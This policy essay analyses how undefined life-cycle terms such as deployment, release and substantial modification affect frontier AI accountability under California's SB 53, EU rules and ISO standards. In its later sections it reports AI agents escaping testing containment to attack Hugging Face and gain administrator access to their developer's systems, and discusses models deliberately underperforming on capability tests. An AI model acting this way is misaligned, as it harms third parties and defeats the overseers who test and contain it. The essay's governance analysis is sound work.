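Google's later documents weaken the argument based on the label. A footnote in Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), updated in May, says that the model it had called "Preview" was now "Experimental (03-25)". The April card for the preview therefore covered the model Google had launched in March. Google's *Start building with Gemini 2.5 Pro* presented the preview as a paid option with higher usage limits, while the experimental version stayed free. When the label in the Gemini app changed in May, Google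 told 9to5Google (2025) that these were "just name changes".

Whether outside tests happen in time depends on the same definition. In Seoul, companies agreed to assess a model's risks before deploying it and to consider outside evaluations where appropriate. TIME reports that Google gave Gemini 2.5 Pro to the UK's AI Security Institute only after 25 March. The institute's work came too late to inform deployment if Google deployed the model in March, but not if deployment began with the production launch.

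In April, Google told Fortune that any suggestion it had reneged on its commitments was "inaccurate". It gave a fuller reply in August, after 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing it of a breach of trust. *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (Nolan, 2025) quotes a spokesperson who said the company was fulfilling its public commitments and that its models undergo rigorous checks, including by the institute and other outside testers. The reply did not give a date for deployment.

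PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025) asked Google to accept that a model is deployed once it is publicly accessible, whatever its label. That definition would have settled the Gemini dispute, but it would not cover the partners' use of Mythos Preview or the 20 companies' access to GPT-5.6, which were more capable models. California's definition can cover those cases, but a company could try to claim its testing exception for an "experimental" launch. That claim would be weak for a product with hundreds of millions of ordinary users.

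### Withdrawing a hosted model

Some ISO life cycles end with retirement, but a developer can also withdraw a model partly or temporarily. *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment*, from Partnership on AI, defines three options in its checklist for hosted frontier models. Restricting a model limits it to fewer uses, suspending it stops all use temporarily while the developer fixes a problem, and retiring it takes it out of service permanently. The developer of a hosted model can do any of these from its own computers.

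A customer who loses access to a model may not know whether it will return. Fortune reported that in June 2026 Anthropic took models offline after a government order that it disputed. Axios names Fable 5 and Mythos 5 as the restricted models. On the day service stops, suspension and retirement look the same to a customer, so a contract that lets the customer leave when a model is "retired" would not help much.

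A developer can also keep a model's weights after retiring it, which is why Partnership on AI recommends continuing to guard retired models against leaks. The developer's staff could even go on using a model that has been retired for customers. California's duties on internal use would then continue to matter for a large developer.

Sometimes a hosted model disappears while its name remains. Users in the forum thread *Is the Gemini 2.5 Pro Experimental model unavailable in AI Studio anymore?* found that the model was gone from Google's developer site but still listed in the documentation. In another post, *Urgent Feedback & Call for Correction*, a developer reported requesting the preview dated 25 March and receiving a response from the one dated 6 May. In Google's model card, the later version scored higher on one set of coding problems (75.6% against 70.4%) and lower on a mathematics exam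 (83.0% against 86.7%). An auditor who repeated an earlier safety test under the old name could have been testing a different model without realising it.

### Why published weights cannot be withdrawn

People who run a model on their own hardware avoid that problem. Solaiman and colleagues point out that local hosting guarantees access to the same version without depending on anyone outside. It also prevents the developer from fixing or removing a dangerous version. Partnership on AI acknowledges that developers will in effect be unable to decommission systems that others build on published weights.

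The checklist for open models nevertheless recommends policies to "recall" a model, covering when to stop hosting it and when to change its licence to limit or prohibit further use. Neither measure deletes the copies people already have. A new licence may not bind people who obtained the model under the old one, particularly if the old terms were irrevocable. Partnership on AI also notes that usually only the rights holder or its agent can enforce a licence. Limiting downloads to approved users offers little protection either, since any of them can pass the files on.

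Removing a very large model from hosting services would still have some effect. Few people own $200,000 worth of chips, so most users depend on a hosting company, which can stop running the model. Removal works less well against a well-funded group, or once someone has distilled the model into a version that runs on a personal computer.

A law that ended a developer's duties at retirement would therefore work reasonably well for hosted models and badly for published ones. Suppose the Californian company publishes its weights, and the software firm builds its insurance claims tool on a downloaded copy. When the company retires the model two years later, it closes its own service, but the claims tool keeps running. If a researcher then finds a dangerous flaw in the model, the company can warn the firm if it knows the firm is using the model.

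## Why no common vocabulary has emerged

The speed of AI research explains much of the confusion over training stages. The term "mid-training", for example, is only a few years old. But "release", "deployment" and "retirement" were ordinary software terms long before generative AI, and the conflicts over them have more to do with people defining them for different purposes and lawmakers often copying earlier texts.

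### Standards take years

ISO and IEC published their basic AI vocabulary on 19 July 2022, four months before OpenAI launched ChatGPT (ISO/IEC, 2022). Their committee then had to amend it for generative AI while training methods kept changing.

| Date | ISO/IEC 22989 | Training methods |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Committee registers the generative AI amendment | |
| Mid-2024 | | "Mid-training" reportedly first appears, in an OpenAI job description |
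| September 2024 | | OpenAI launches o1, trained with large-scale reinforcement learning |
| October 2024 | Ballot opens on a committee draft | |
| January 2025 | | DeepSeek publishes R1, also trained with large-scale reinforcement learning |
| August 2025 | Voting opens on the full draft | |
| October 2025 | Work begins on a second amendment | Two surveys try to define mid-training |
| November 2025 | Voting closes on the full draft | |
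| March 2027 | Listed date of European publication | |

The committee registered the amendment about eight months before the first reported use of "mid-training". ISO/IEC opened the ballot on the committee draft a month after o1 came out. By the time national bodies received the full draft, both mid-training and large-scale reinforcement learning were common, but "mid-training" still had no agreed meaning. *Reinforcement Mid-Training* (September 2025) described it as a stage that had "only recently emerged" and set out a way to use reinforcement learning within it. A February 2026 revision of *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* still reported that the term had no standard definition. If the committee had defined the term in 2024, it might well have needed to rewrite the entry before publication.

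Speed explains much less about the older terms. Developers were already pre-training and fine-tuning language models in 2018. The committee had time to define both terms but chose to define others in the draft, including retrieval-augmented generation, a name that dates from 2020.

### Some stages have no natural boundary

Researchers would struggle to agree on some boundaries even if training methods stopped changing. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* treats continued pre-training as the extreme case of mid-training, in which the share of general data falls to zero. By that definition, training on 99% code and 1% general text would be mid-training, although it would be almost identical to training on code alone, which would be continued pre-training.

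The start of mid-training is just as flexible. The paper's experiments used small models trained on 128 billion tokens. The researchers added mathematical data after about a third of the training steps, but code after only a tenth. If the code phase ran to the end, as the set-up implies, it was about nine times as long as the phase before it. Yet the paper describes mid-training as typically shorter than pre-training.

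Surveys of post-training also divide it in different ways. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) compares several of them. One divides post-training into fine-tuning, alignment, reasoning, efficiency, and integration and adaptation. Another covers supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning from feedback, and test-time compute, which is the computation a model uses while answering a question. The 2026 survey sorts methods by whether the model learns from its own attempts or from text from elsewhere. Each division suits the survey's research question. But a regulator who adopted the definition that includes test-time compute would count work that doesn't change the model's parameters as post-training.

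### Definitions do different jobs

The Institute for Law & AI's *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, a literature review by Matthijs Maas, collects 101 definitions of 69 terms for advanced AI. It gives three reasons for defining AI. People who build AI need to agree on which techniques and goals belong to their field, those who study its effects on society may need a definition that includes the people who develop and maintain it, and regulators need to specify what the law applies to.

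The review is about names for kinds of AI, but its reasoning also applies to life-cycle stages. One definition of "deployment" or "modification" could hardly satisfy engineers, legislators and customers alike. An engineer planning the Californian company's launch needs a list of deployment tasks and can accept that some of them overlap with testing. A legislator needs the term to refer to an event with a date. The insurer that buys the claims tool wants its contract to require notice whenever the tool might start giving different answers, whether from further training or a new filter.

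Krafft, Young and colleagues (*Defining AI in Policy versus Practice*, 2019) looked for a similar split in how people define AI itself. They ran two surveys, of 98 and 86 AI researchers, and compared the results with 40 policy documents from governments, companies and other organisations. In the second survey, 65% of researchers preferred an example definition based on sound reasoning or achieving goals over one based on resemblance to humans. In the policy documents, 57% of the definitions compared AI with human thought or behaviour. Fifteen of the documents made recommendations about AI without defining it.

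This is good evidence that the two groups favoured different kinds of definition, but only 18 researchers wrote their own definitions, and the policy documents were mostly ethical guidance, which does not need to be as precise as a statute. The study also predates the current generation of models.

Krafft and colleagues found more agreement when they asked researchers about particular technologies. About 93% classed Apple's voice assistant Siri as AI, 80% did so for automated licence plate readers, and none did for binoculars. Only the Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner, divided them sharply, with 60% calling it AI. People can therefore agree on most cases without sharing a definition. Legal disputes tend to be about the remaining cases, such as the access that fifty firms received in April.

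### Lawmakers copy earlier texts

Cavello, Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Technologies of our Time*, trace almost all legal definitions of AI to four sources. Their handbook for Aspen Digital, a policy programme of the Aspen Institute, identifies these as:

- a US defence authorisation act of 2018
- the OECD's 2019 Recommendation
- a 2019 US bill on automated decision systems
- the EU AI Act's category of general-purpose AI.

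The handbook draws on interviews and conversations with legislative staff and drafters. Drafters often reused a definition whole, edited it lightly or combined it with another. They had little information about the assumptions behind the original, and sometimes lost the accompanying terms that had limited its scope.

The defence act's definition served the Defense Department's need to coordinate and budget for AI. It has five alternative descriptions, one of which covers any set of techniques "designed to approximate a cognitive task". That breadth helped the department fund many kinds of work, but the definition could also cover ordinary statistical software. Later federal definitions were based on it, and Cavello and colleagues report that this caused problems in regulation, which needs more precision.

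Copied definitions can also become outdated when the original is revised. The US National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020 took much of its definition of AI from the OECD, including the phrase "human-defined objectives". The OECD has since revised its definition to allow for implicit objectives and generated content, but the US statute still has the old wording. The wording of statutes has mattered more since 2024, when the Supreme Court weakened federal agencies' authority to interpret unclear ones.

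California's definition of a foundation model began as a sentence in a 2021 paper from Stanford University. The drafters removed a technical phrase about how such models learn and added a requirement that the model be designed for general output, probably influenced by debates over the EU's AI Act. Cavello and colleagues describe terms in the resulting definition, such as "broad data set", as "under-defined" and expect disputes over them.

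Copying can also make laws more consistent. Because New York reused California's definition of "deploy", a company can apply one test in both states, though New York also inherited the undefined term "release". The EU took "placing on the market" from its older product law, which is one reason EU duties begin at a different event from California's.

The evidence for copying is strong, because anyone can compare the texts. Copying explains why related laws agree and unrelated ones don't, but it explains little about developers' own terms, such as "mid-training", which did not come from legislation.

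### Outsiders see little of the training

An outsider cannot tell mid-training from continued pre-training without the developer's training records, and California does not require transparency reports to include them. The California Legislature's committee analysis of SB 53 noted that model cards "vary widely in detail and depth".

Companies may also redact trade secrets from what they publish, as long as they explain the redaction. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups objected even to explaining redactions, and wanted the law not to require the disclosure of confidential information.

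Secrecy makes it harder to notice that two companies use a word differently, and harder for a standards committee to learn what developers do. But it probably didn't cause these differences. The makers of OLMo 2 publish their training data and code, and other developers still use "mid-training" differently from them.

### Who benefits from loose terms

A vague term can help legislators agree on a bill and give companies more freedom in complying with it. The drafting history of SB 53 gives some evidence of compromise. According to the California Legislature, legislators narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns". They revised definitions and folded "dangerous capabilities" into "catastrophic risk". Instead of letting the attorney general adjust by regulation which developers the law covers, they had the Department of Technology make annual recommendations. This removed a quick way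 to correct one of the law's main definitions.

The analysis does not link the undefined phrase "substantially modified" to any such bargain. The lack of a definition may be convenient for the large developers that have to explain how they apply the phrase, but the analysis does not show that they asked for it.

The Chamber of Commerce and the trade groups, representing the companies, wanted some terms made clearer. They asked the legislature to state that a frontier developer has no duties for a model that an unaffiliated company has substantially modified. Otherwise, they wrote, "accountability will be muddled". They also criticised the whistleblower rules as subjective and asked for a "brightline threshold". These requests would all have limited developers' duties, which shows more interest in narrow terms than in vague ones. The parts of the letter quoted in the analysis do not propose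 a test for substantial modification.

There are also good reasons to leave a term open. Krafft and colleagues quote the computer scientist Philip Agre, who wrote in 1997 that the lack of a precise definition of AI had probably helped the field "to grow, blossom, and advance". Lawmakers who define a term early may choose badly and be unable to change it later. The Institute for Law & AI gives the example of American export controls on "high-performance computers" in the 1990s, which started at a threshold of 195 million theoretical operations per second. The government had to update the threshold six times within a decade, and the controls still became less and less effective.

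Compromise is a documented reason why California has limited power to update its definitions. There is much weaker evidence that companies or legislators deliberately kept life-cycle terms vague.

### How medical device regulators settled their terms

Medical device regulators faced a similar problem and solved much of it. In 1992 regulators and manufacturers from the United States, the EU, Canada, Japan and Australia formed the Global Harmonization Task Force. The task force published model definitions of "medical device", "manufacturer" and other terms for governments to use in their own rules. The definition of a medical device in ISO 13485, the international quality standard for device makers, comes from the task force's 2012 text. A successor group of regulators added definitions for medical software in 2013.

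The regulators who helped write the terms also controlled access to the market. A manufacturer generally could not sell a higher-risk device until a regulator or an approved body had reviewed it, so disagreements over wording came up in actual applications. The manufacturer also had to state the device's intended use, so reviewers could compare later changes against it. California's law does not require frontier AI developers to get this kind of approval, and a general-purpose model has no single intended use.

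Even with these advantages, agreement took about twenty years and is still incomplete. American quality rules have incorporated ISO 13485 since February 2026, but the definition of "device" in the older US statute overrides the one in the standard.

Device regulators have no exact test for modifications either. In the United States, the maker of a device cleared through the usual notification process must notify the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) again if a change could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness. That standard is hardly more precise than California's "substantially modified". But the FDA published guidance with flowcharts in 1997 and replaced it in 2017 with a version that includes worked examples. A manufacturer that has changed a material or a piece of software can compare its case with these examples, whereas SB 53 leaves large AI developers to write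 their own test.

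## Whether undefined terms weaken accountability, and what would help

The case for a common vocabulary rests on four premises:

1. Safety duties begin at events in a model's life cycle, such as deployment or substantial modification.
2. Laws, standards and developers leave these events undefined or define them in conflicting ways.
3. A company can therefore avoid a duty, two companies can each leave it to the other, or both can publish reports that nobody can compare.
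4. Shared definitions would solve these problems.

The first premise holds for California's transparency reports, which are due when a developer deploys a new or substantially modified model. Other duties have different triggers, so a large developer that is unsure of its deployment date must still publish a safety framework under New York law and send both states incident reports and regular summaries of risk from internal use.

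### Statutes that define their own terms

A lawyer could object to the second premise because most statutes define their own terms. A company that wants to know whether it has deployed a model under SB 53 doesn't need the EU's AI Act or ISO/IEC 5338 to use California's definition. Courts also often interpret undefined words, usually starting from their ordinary meaning. The FDA has regulated modified devices for decades with a similarly loose test.

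This objection removes much of the worry about conflicting definitions. Conflicts between California's and the EU's definitions raise costs for companies that work in both places and can mislead a careless compliance officer, but they don't create a gap in either law.

Words that trigger a duty but aren't defined in the same statute are a bigger problem. For example, California and New York require a model to be reviewed before it is used "extensively" inside the company. Kwon and Casper found another example in Europe, where providers of models with systemic risk must reassess a model when its capabilities change materially, but decide for themselves what counts as material. A court could settle what either word means, but only after someone noticed a possible breach and brought a case. Until then, companies can follow their own interpretation.

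### An exclusion that lawmakers chose

Legislators deliberately leave some models out of a law. California's definition of deployment excludes access given mainly for testing, presumably so that developers can have outsiders evaluate a model before its transparency report is due. An objection to that exclusion is an objection to the law's scope, which a clearer definition would not change.

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 involved models that OpenAI was still testing. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Politico report that the attack fell outside California's disclosure and enforcement rules. OpenAI disclosed it anyway, and Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes days later. SB 53 does require reports of some incidents during internal use. But its definition of a reportable incident leaves out most break-ins that injure nobody,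 and a more precise definition of deployment would not have changed that.

In August, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to frontier models in training or evaluation. Developers would have to monitor these models for serious incidents, which OpenAI would define as conduct that could get past a third party's security controls and compromise its confidential information. OpenAI had lobbied against SB 53 the year before, and Fortune (2026) reported one expert's view that the change might also protect OpenAI's lead by creating an obstacle for competitors.

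That definition is narrow. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed against OpenAI in November, alleges that experimental agents also broke into OpenAI's own infrastructure and gained administrator-level access to critical systems. Such an attack might not count under OpenAI's proposal, because the systems did not belong to a third party.

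### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

Evidence for the third premise would be a case in which an unclear life-cycle term helped a company avoid a duty. One possible case is GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI released on 5 February 2026. Within days the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking its own safety framework and therefore of violating SB 53, which makes such frameworks binding.

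OpenAI treated the model as its first with "High" capability in cybersecurity. For models at that level, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework calls for security controls, safeguards against misuse before external deployment, and safeguards against misalignment "for large-scale internal deployment". The Midas Project argued that OpenAI had launched the model without the misalignment safeguards.

OpenAI replied that a model needs these safeguards only if it also has long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). A spokesperson, citing indirect tests and the judgement of internal experts, said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown this ability. The Midas Project answered that OpenAI could not prove this, since an earlier, weaker model already led global benchmarks for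 completing tasks autonomously.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) acknowledges that the framework's wording is "ambiguous" and says OpenAI will clarify it. The framework lists its requirements in a table with separate columns for abilities, the risks they create and the safeguards against those risks. The entry on misalignment safeguards does not mention autonomy, but the risk description beside it does. OpenAI can fairly argue that the two entries should be read together, because the safeguards column is headed "Risk-specific safeguard guidelines".

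The rest of the framework makes that reading less natural. A second table suggests a misalignment report for any model that combines long-range autonomy with High capability in any main risk category. If the cybersecurity entry also applied only to autonomous models, it would add little to this. The entry for biological and chemical risk has no equivalent requirement, which suggests that the drafters wanted something extra for cybersecurity. The forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* gives much the same interpretation as the Midas Project, but qualifies it with "probably". Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, saw no ambiguity.

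The answer mattered because, if the requirement applied, OpenAI had probably not met it. According to the system card, the company reviewed internal use only after it happened, and this monitoring would not have been adequate for a report on misalignment safeguards. The company also had no robust test for long-range autonomy.

The table uses the life-cycle term "large-scale internal deployment" without specifying how many users or tasks make a deployment large-scale. But OpenAI acknowledged that it had deployed the model internally and was monitoring staff use. The reported dispute was about whether the requirement had an unstated condition concerning the model's abilities, and a shared definition of deployment would not have resolved that.

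The case therefore supports the claim that a company can interpret its own unclear rule in its favour after a launch, which is broader than the third premise. Even that support is limited, because nobody with authority has found OpenAI's reading wrong. The attorney general's office would not confirm or deny an investigation, and no public decision has followed. The dispute over Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro fits the third premise better, because it did depend on the meaning of "release", but the promises involved were voluntary.

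There is even less evidence that unclear terms leave a duty unassigned. As the EU guidelines word the one-third test, two firms could each modify a model without either becoming responsible for the combined result, but this example is hypothetical.

### Weak enforcement and secrecy

In September, the Midas Project made a further accusation that did not depend on a difficult definition. In May, OpenAI had published its Frontier Governance Framework, the document it uses to comply with SB 53. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that the framework commits the company to rating each new model from one to three in four risk categories: cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The safety reports for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra did not include these ratings.

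OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied, and that the document explains how its existing practices align with regulatory requirements. OpenAI did not dispute in its reply that these were new models. Anyone can check whether the ratings appear by reading three safety reports. Better vocabulary would not help answer the remaining questions, which are whether OpenAI assigned the ratings privately, whether that would be enough, and whether the state will act.

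Secrecy is a second rival explanation for weak accountability. In late September, the California Department of Justice announced that the state had demanded information from OpenAI in its investigation of the Hugging Face attack (*As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). By mid-November the state had sued, and Johnson reported that the state accused OpenAI of obstructing the investigation (*California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, 2026). According to the department, OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about.

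These are allegations, but they suggest that even a state with legal power to demand records can struggle to find out what happened during testing. The complaint's cover lists laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. These laws don't depend on whether OpenAI had deployed the models, so California could bring a case about testing without first settling what deployment means.

Definitions would still matter if enforcement were strong. The complaint alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. That total depends on what OpenAI counts as losing control. A developer that counted only escapes onto the public internet might report a much smaller number for the same events, and a regulator comparing the two totals would wrongly conclude that the second developer was safer.

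Regulators in other industries rely less on what companies choose to report. Kwon and Casper point out that US Nuclear Regulatory Commission inspectors work inside nuclear plants and see live monitoring data, and that drug companies must submit trial protocols and results to the FDA before and during testing. An inspector who could see a developer's training and access logs would know what a model was doing in February even if the company did not consider it deployed.

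### What it takes to compare documents by stage

The best-supported part of the third premise is that nobody can compare the reports, since developers in California can choose their own tests for substantial modification. Two studies that sorted large collections of documents by life-cycle stage show how much work comparison takes.

*The "Who", "What", and "How" of Responsible AI Governance* (Kuehnert, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reviews practical tools, such as questionnaires and software, that help organisations use AI responsibly. The researchers searched Google Scholar and Scopus for combinations of terms such as "AI governance" and "AI assurance", and took the top 100 papers for each. Removing duplicates left 1,313 papers, of which 416 were relevant. From these and five earlier reviews, they kept 226 tools that gave concrete guidance and identified who should use them or which stage they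 addressed.

They sorted the tools into nine stages, from deciding whether an AI system is worth building to monitoring it in use, and by role, from an organisation's leaders to the people its systems affect. Two of the researchers first labelled a small sample independently. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance).

Agreement was 0.883 for stages and 0.824 for roles, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. For stages, disagreements were about 12% as common as they would have been with random labelling.

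People can therefore sort documents by stage consistently if they share a list and some rules. One rule was to label each tool by the stage it addresses, even if people use it at a different stage. A model card, for instance, went under statistical modelling because it describes the model, although users read it after deployment. Without that rule, two careful people could have put the card in different stages.

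The agreement is less encouraging for legal purposes. Kuehnert and colleagues had already excluded works with vague roles such as "AI practitioners", which probably removed some of the hardest cases. They also define deployment circularly, as "the process of deploying the model into a larger decision system". That was good enough for sorting papers, but the Californian company could not use it to determine whether deployment happened in February or April.

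Most of the tools were for designers and developers working on data or models, and far fewer were for deployers or the deployment stage. Only 36.3% of the tools, about 82, came with any evidence that their creators had checked whether they were usable or effective, and the review counted even a hypothetical case study. Even if a regulator defined the date of deployment precisely, it might still have few proven tools for checking what a company did on that date.

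The AI Risk Initiative at MIT used a large language model to decide which of six stages, taken from an OECD scheme, each law or other governance document in the AGORA archive covers. One document can cover several stages. The documents mentioned risks most often in connection with deployment and with operation and monitoring, and less often with collecting and processing data. The initiative concluded that current governance favours later controls over early intervention. Its summary gives no counts, so the size of the difference is unclear.

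This kind of sorting shows which subjects laws cover but can hide the conflicts between them. A researcher could apply the label "deploy" both to California's duty to publish a report before supplying a model to outsiders and to the EU's duties on businesses that use high-risk systems, although these duties concern different events and usually different companies. To compare them, the researcher would also have to record who must act, which event starts the duty and how to determine when that event happened.

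Comparing what developers report is even harder, which weakens the fourth premise. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary on a policy blueprint from OpenAI, argues that comparable transparency reports depend on evaluation methods that do not yet exist, including measures of loss of control. If two companies agreed on what counts as the date of deployment but tested for different things, their reports would still not be comparable.

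### One international standard

Standards committees and regulators could agree on a single set of terms for national laws to adopt. Medical device regulators did much of this. Sun and colleagues favour something similar for "model" and "system", with a common technical meaning for each term and separate legal provisions on scope.

The main drawback of a standard is how long it takes to develop, as the slow progress of the generative AI amendment to ISO/IEC 22989 shows. A standard also has no legal force until a law or contract refers to it. Once one does, the standard's definitions can become outdated, and companies can stay just below any exact threshold, for example by stopping training at 32% to avoid meeting the one-third test.

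A standard would work best for events that change slowly. It could give separate names to a model's announcement, its first supply to selected users, its opening to the public and the publication of its weights. California could then replace the undefined "release date" in its transparency reports with the date of each event that has taken place. The Californian company would enter April for selected users and June for the public, instead of having to choose one. "Mid-training" would be harder to standardize because its meaning is still changing.

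### Published mappings between vocabularies

A mapping shows how the terms in one vocabulary correspond to those in another, without changing either. NIST already publishes such mappings, which it calls crosswalks, between its AI Risk Management Framework and other guidance. They are quicker to produce than a standard and don't require anyone to change a law.

For the February event in the running example, a mapping would show that the Californian company has deployed the model under ISO/IEC 5338 but not under SB 53. In the Partnership on AI's terms, the model is in "closed development", and in the EU the company has arguably put a system into service. A compliance officer who checked the mapping would be less likely to interpret one jurisdiction's duty using a definition from elsewhere.

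Mappings are not binding in a dispute, and someone must revise them whenever either text changes. They can also make two terms look equivalent when they only overlap. A good mapping should leave a cell empty where one vocabulary has no matching term.

OpenAI described its Frontier Governance Framework as explaining how its practices align with regulation, which is the purpose of a mapping. But according to the Midas Project's analysis, as Forlini reported it, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has no assessment for loss of control, one of the four categories in the Frontier Governance Framework. A table comparing the two would have had an empty cell for that category, showing in May that results from the Preparedness Framework could not supply every rating OpenAI had promised.

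### A separate trigger for each duty

Legislators could also tie fewer duties to a single event. Customers matter to a duty to inform the public about a product, but they have little to do with a duty to protect a model's weights. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework already sets a different starting point for each kind of safeguard for High cybersecurity capability. OpenAI's request to California would likewise add a monitoring duty during training without changing when transparency reports are due.

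For the Californian company, a law built on this principle might look like this:

| Duty | Trigger | Date in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Protect the weights against theft | Tests first find a specified dangerous ability | December, if tests during reinforcement learning find it |
| Send the regulator a confidential risk summary | Staff first use the model outside an isolated environment | February |
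| Publish a transparency report | Outsiders first use the model for ordinary work | April, if the fifty firms do so |
| Publish an assessment of misuse by the general public | Anyone can sign up | June |
| Assess the model with its safeguards removed | The company decides to publish the weights | Before publication |

This limits the damage that any one unclear term can do. If the company and the regulator disagreed about whether the fifty firms were doing ordinary work, the transparency report might be late, but the weights would already be secure and the regulator would already know about the model.

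The drawback is that the company has to track five events instead of one, and legislators have to define them all. The terms "ordinary work" and "isolated environment" could themselves cause disputes. The burden would be heaviest for smaller developers, which partly supports the concern about OpenAI's competitors. Legislators could reduce that burden by applying the earliest triggers only to models with seriously dangerous abilities.

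### Definitions that developers declare

California already relies partly on developers' own definitions of some terms, such as substantial modification. Developers know more about their models than legislators do, and they can revise a definition faster. Sun and colleagues support a similar approach to defining the boundary of a model.

The drawback is that the company writes the rule it must follow. The Midas Project's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes the standards companies write for themselves as largely inadequate. To make the declarations easier to compare, a regulator could require every developer to define the same short list of terms before a launch, with a worked example for each, and publish the old and new wording whenever a definition changed.

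Courts often interpret an ambiguous contract term against the party that wrote it. SB 53 could also adopt this rule for safety frameworks. OpenAI admitted that its framework's wording was ambiguous, so under such a rule it would have needed misalignment safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex, or a published amendment to the framework before the launch.

Such a rule could also discourage specific promises. Nolan reports that Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, described SB 53's minimum as little more than adopting "a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and being honest about it. A developer that had never mentioned misalignment safeguards would have had no promise about them to break. The rule would therefore need a list of subjects that every framework must address in specific terms.

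### Triggers based on capability or access

A duty can instead begin when a model gains a dangerous ability or gets access to something it could damage. Anthropic and OpenAI use capability thresholds in their frameworks, and Delaney and colleagues would require a new report when the risk from internal use rises. Charnock and colleagues would tie reports to access, requiring one for each new privileged task, such as writing training code.

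Capability triggers can apply long before a launch. When OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it intended to deploy, it cited its Critical threshold for cybersecurity as one reason. A duty that began at deployment would not yet have applied to those models.

However, abilities are hard to measure. OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High without definitive evidence that it met the definition, because the model had passed all three of its indicator tests. One test measures how consistently a model can find and exploit flaws in web applications. GPT-5.3-Codex scored 90% and its predecessor 87%, but OpenAI had judged the predecessor too inconsistent for the High level. If duties depend on such small differences, developers and regulators will argue about test conditions instead of deployment dates.

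A model may also perform worse in a test than in real use, because the testers did not bring out its full ability or because it deliberately underperformed. OpenAI's framework addresses deliberate underperformance by using tests that overcome it or by assuming a cautious upper limit for the model's ability. Capability triggers need clear wording too, since the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex was about whether a capability condition applied.

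Access is easier to check because computer systems can log the permissions a company grants. If the Californian company gave its coding agent permission in March to edit the next model's training code, the log would show the date, and a new report could be due even though the agent had not changed. A law would have to specify which permissions require a new report, and a long list could lead to reports about routine work.

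A rule based only on granted permissions would have missed the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI had meant to confine those agents to its research environment, but they escaped and reached the internet. To cover such a case, the duty would have to begin when a developer tests a model that has advanced hacking skills, and it would have to include assessing what the model could reach if its containment failed.
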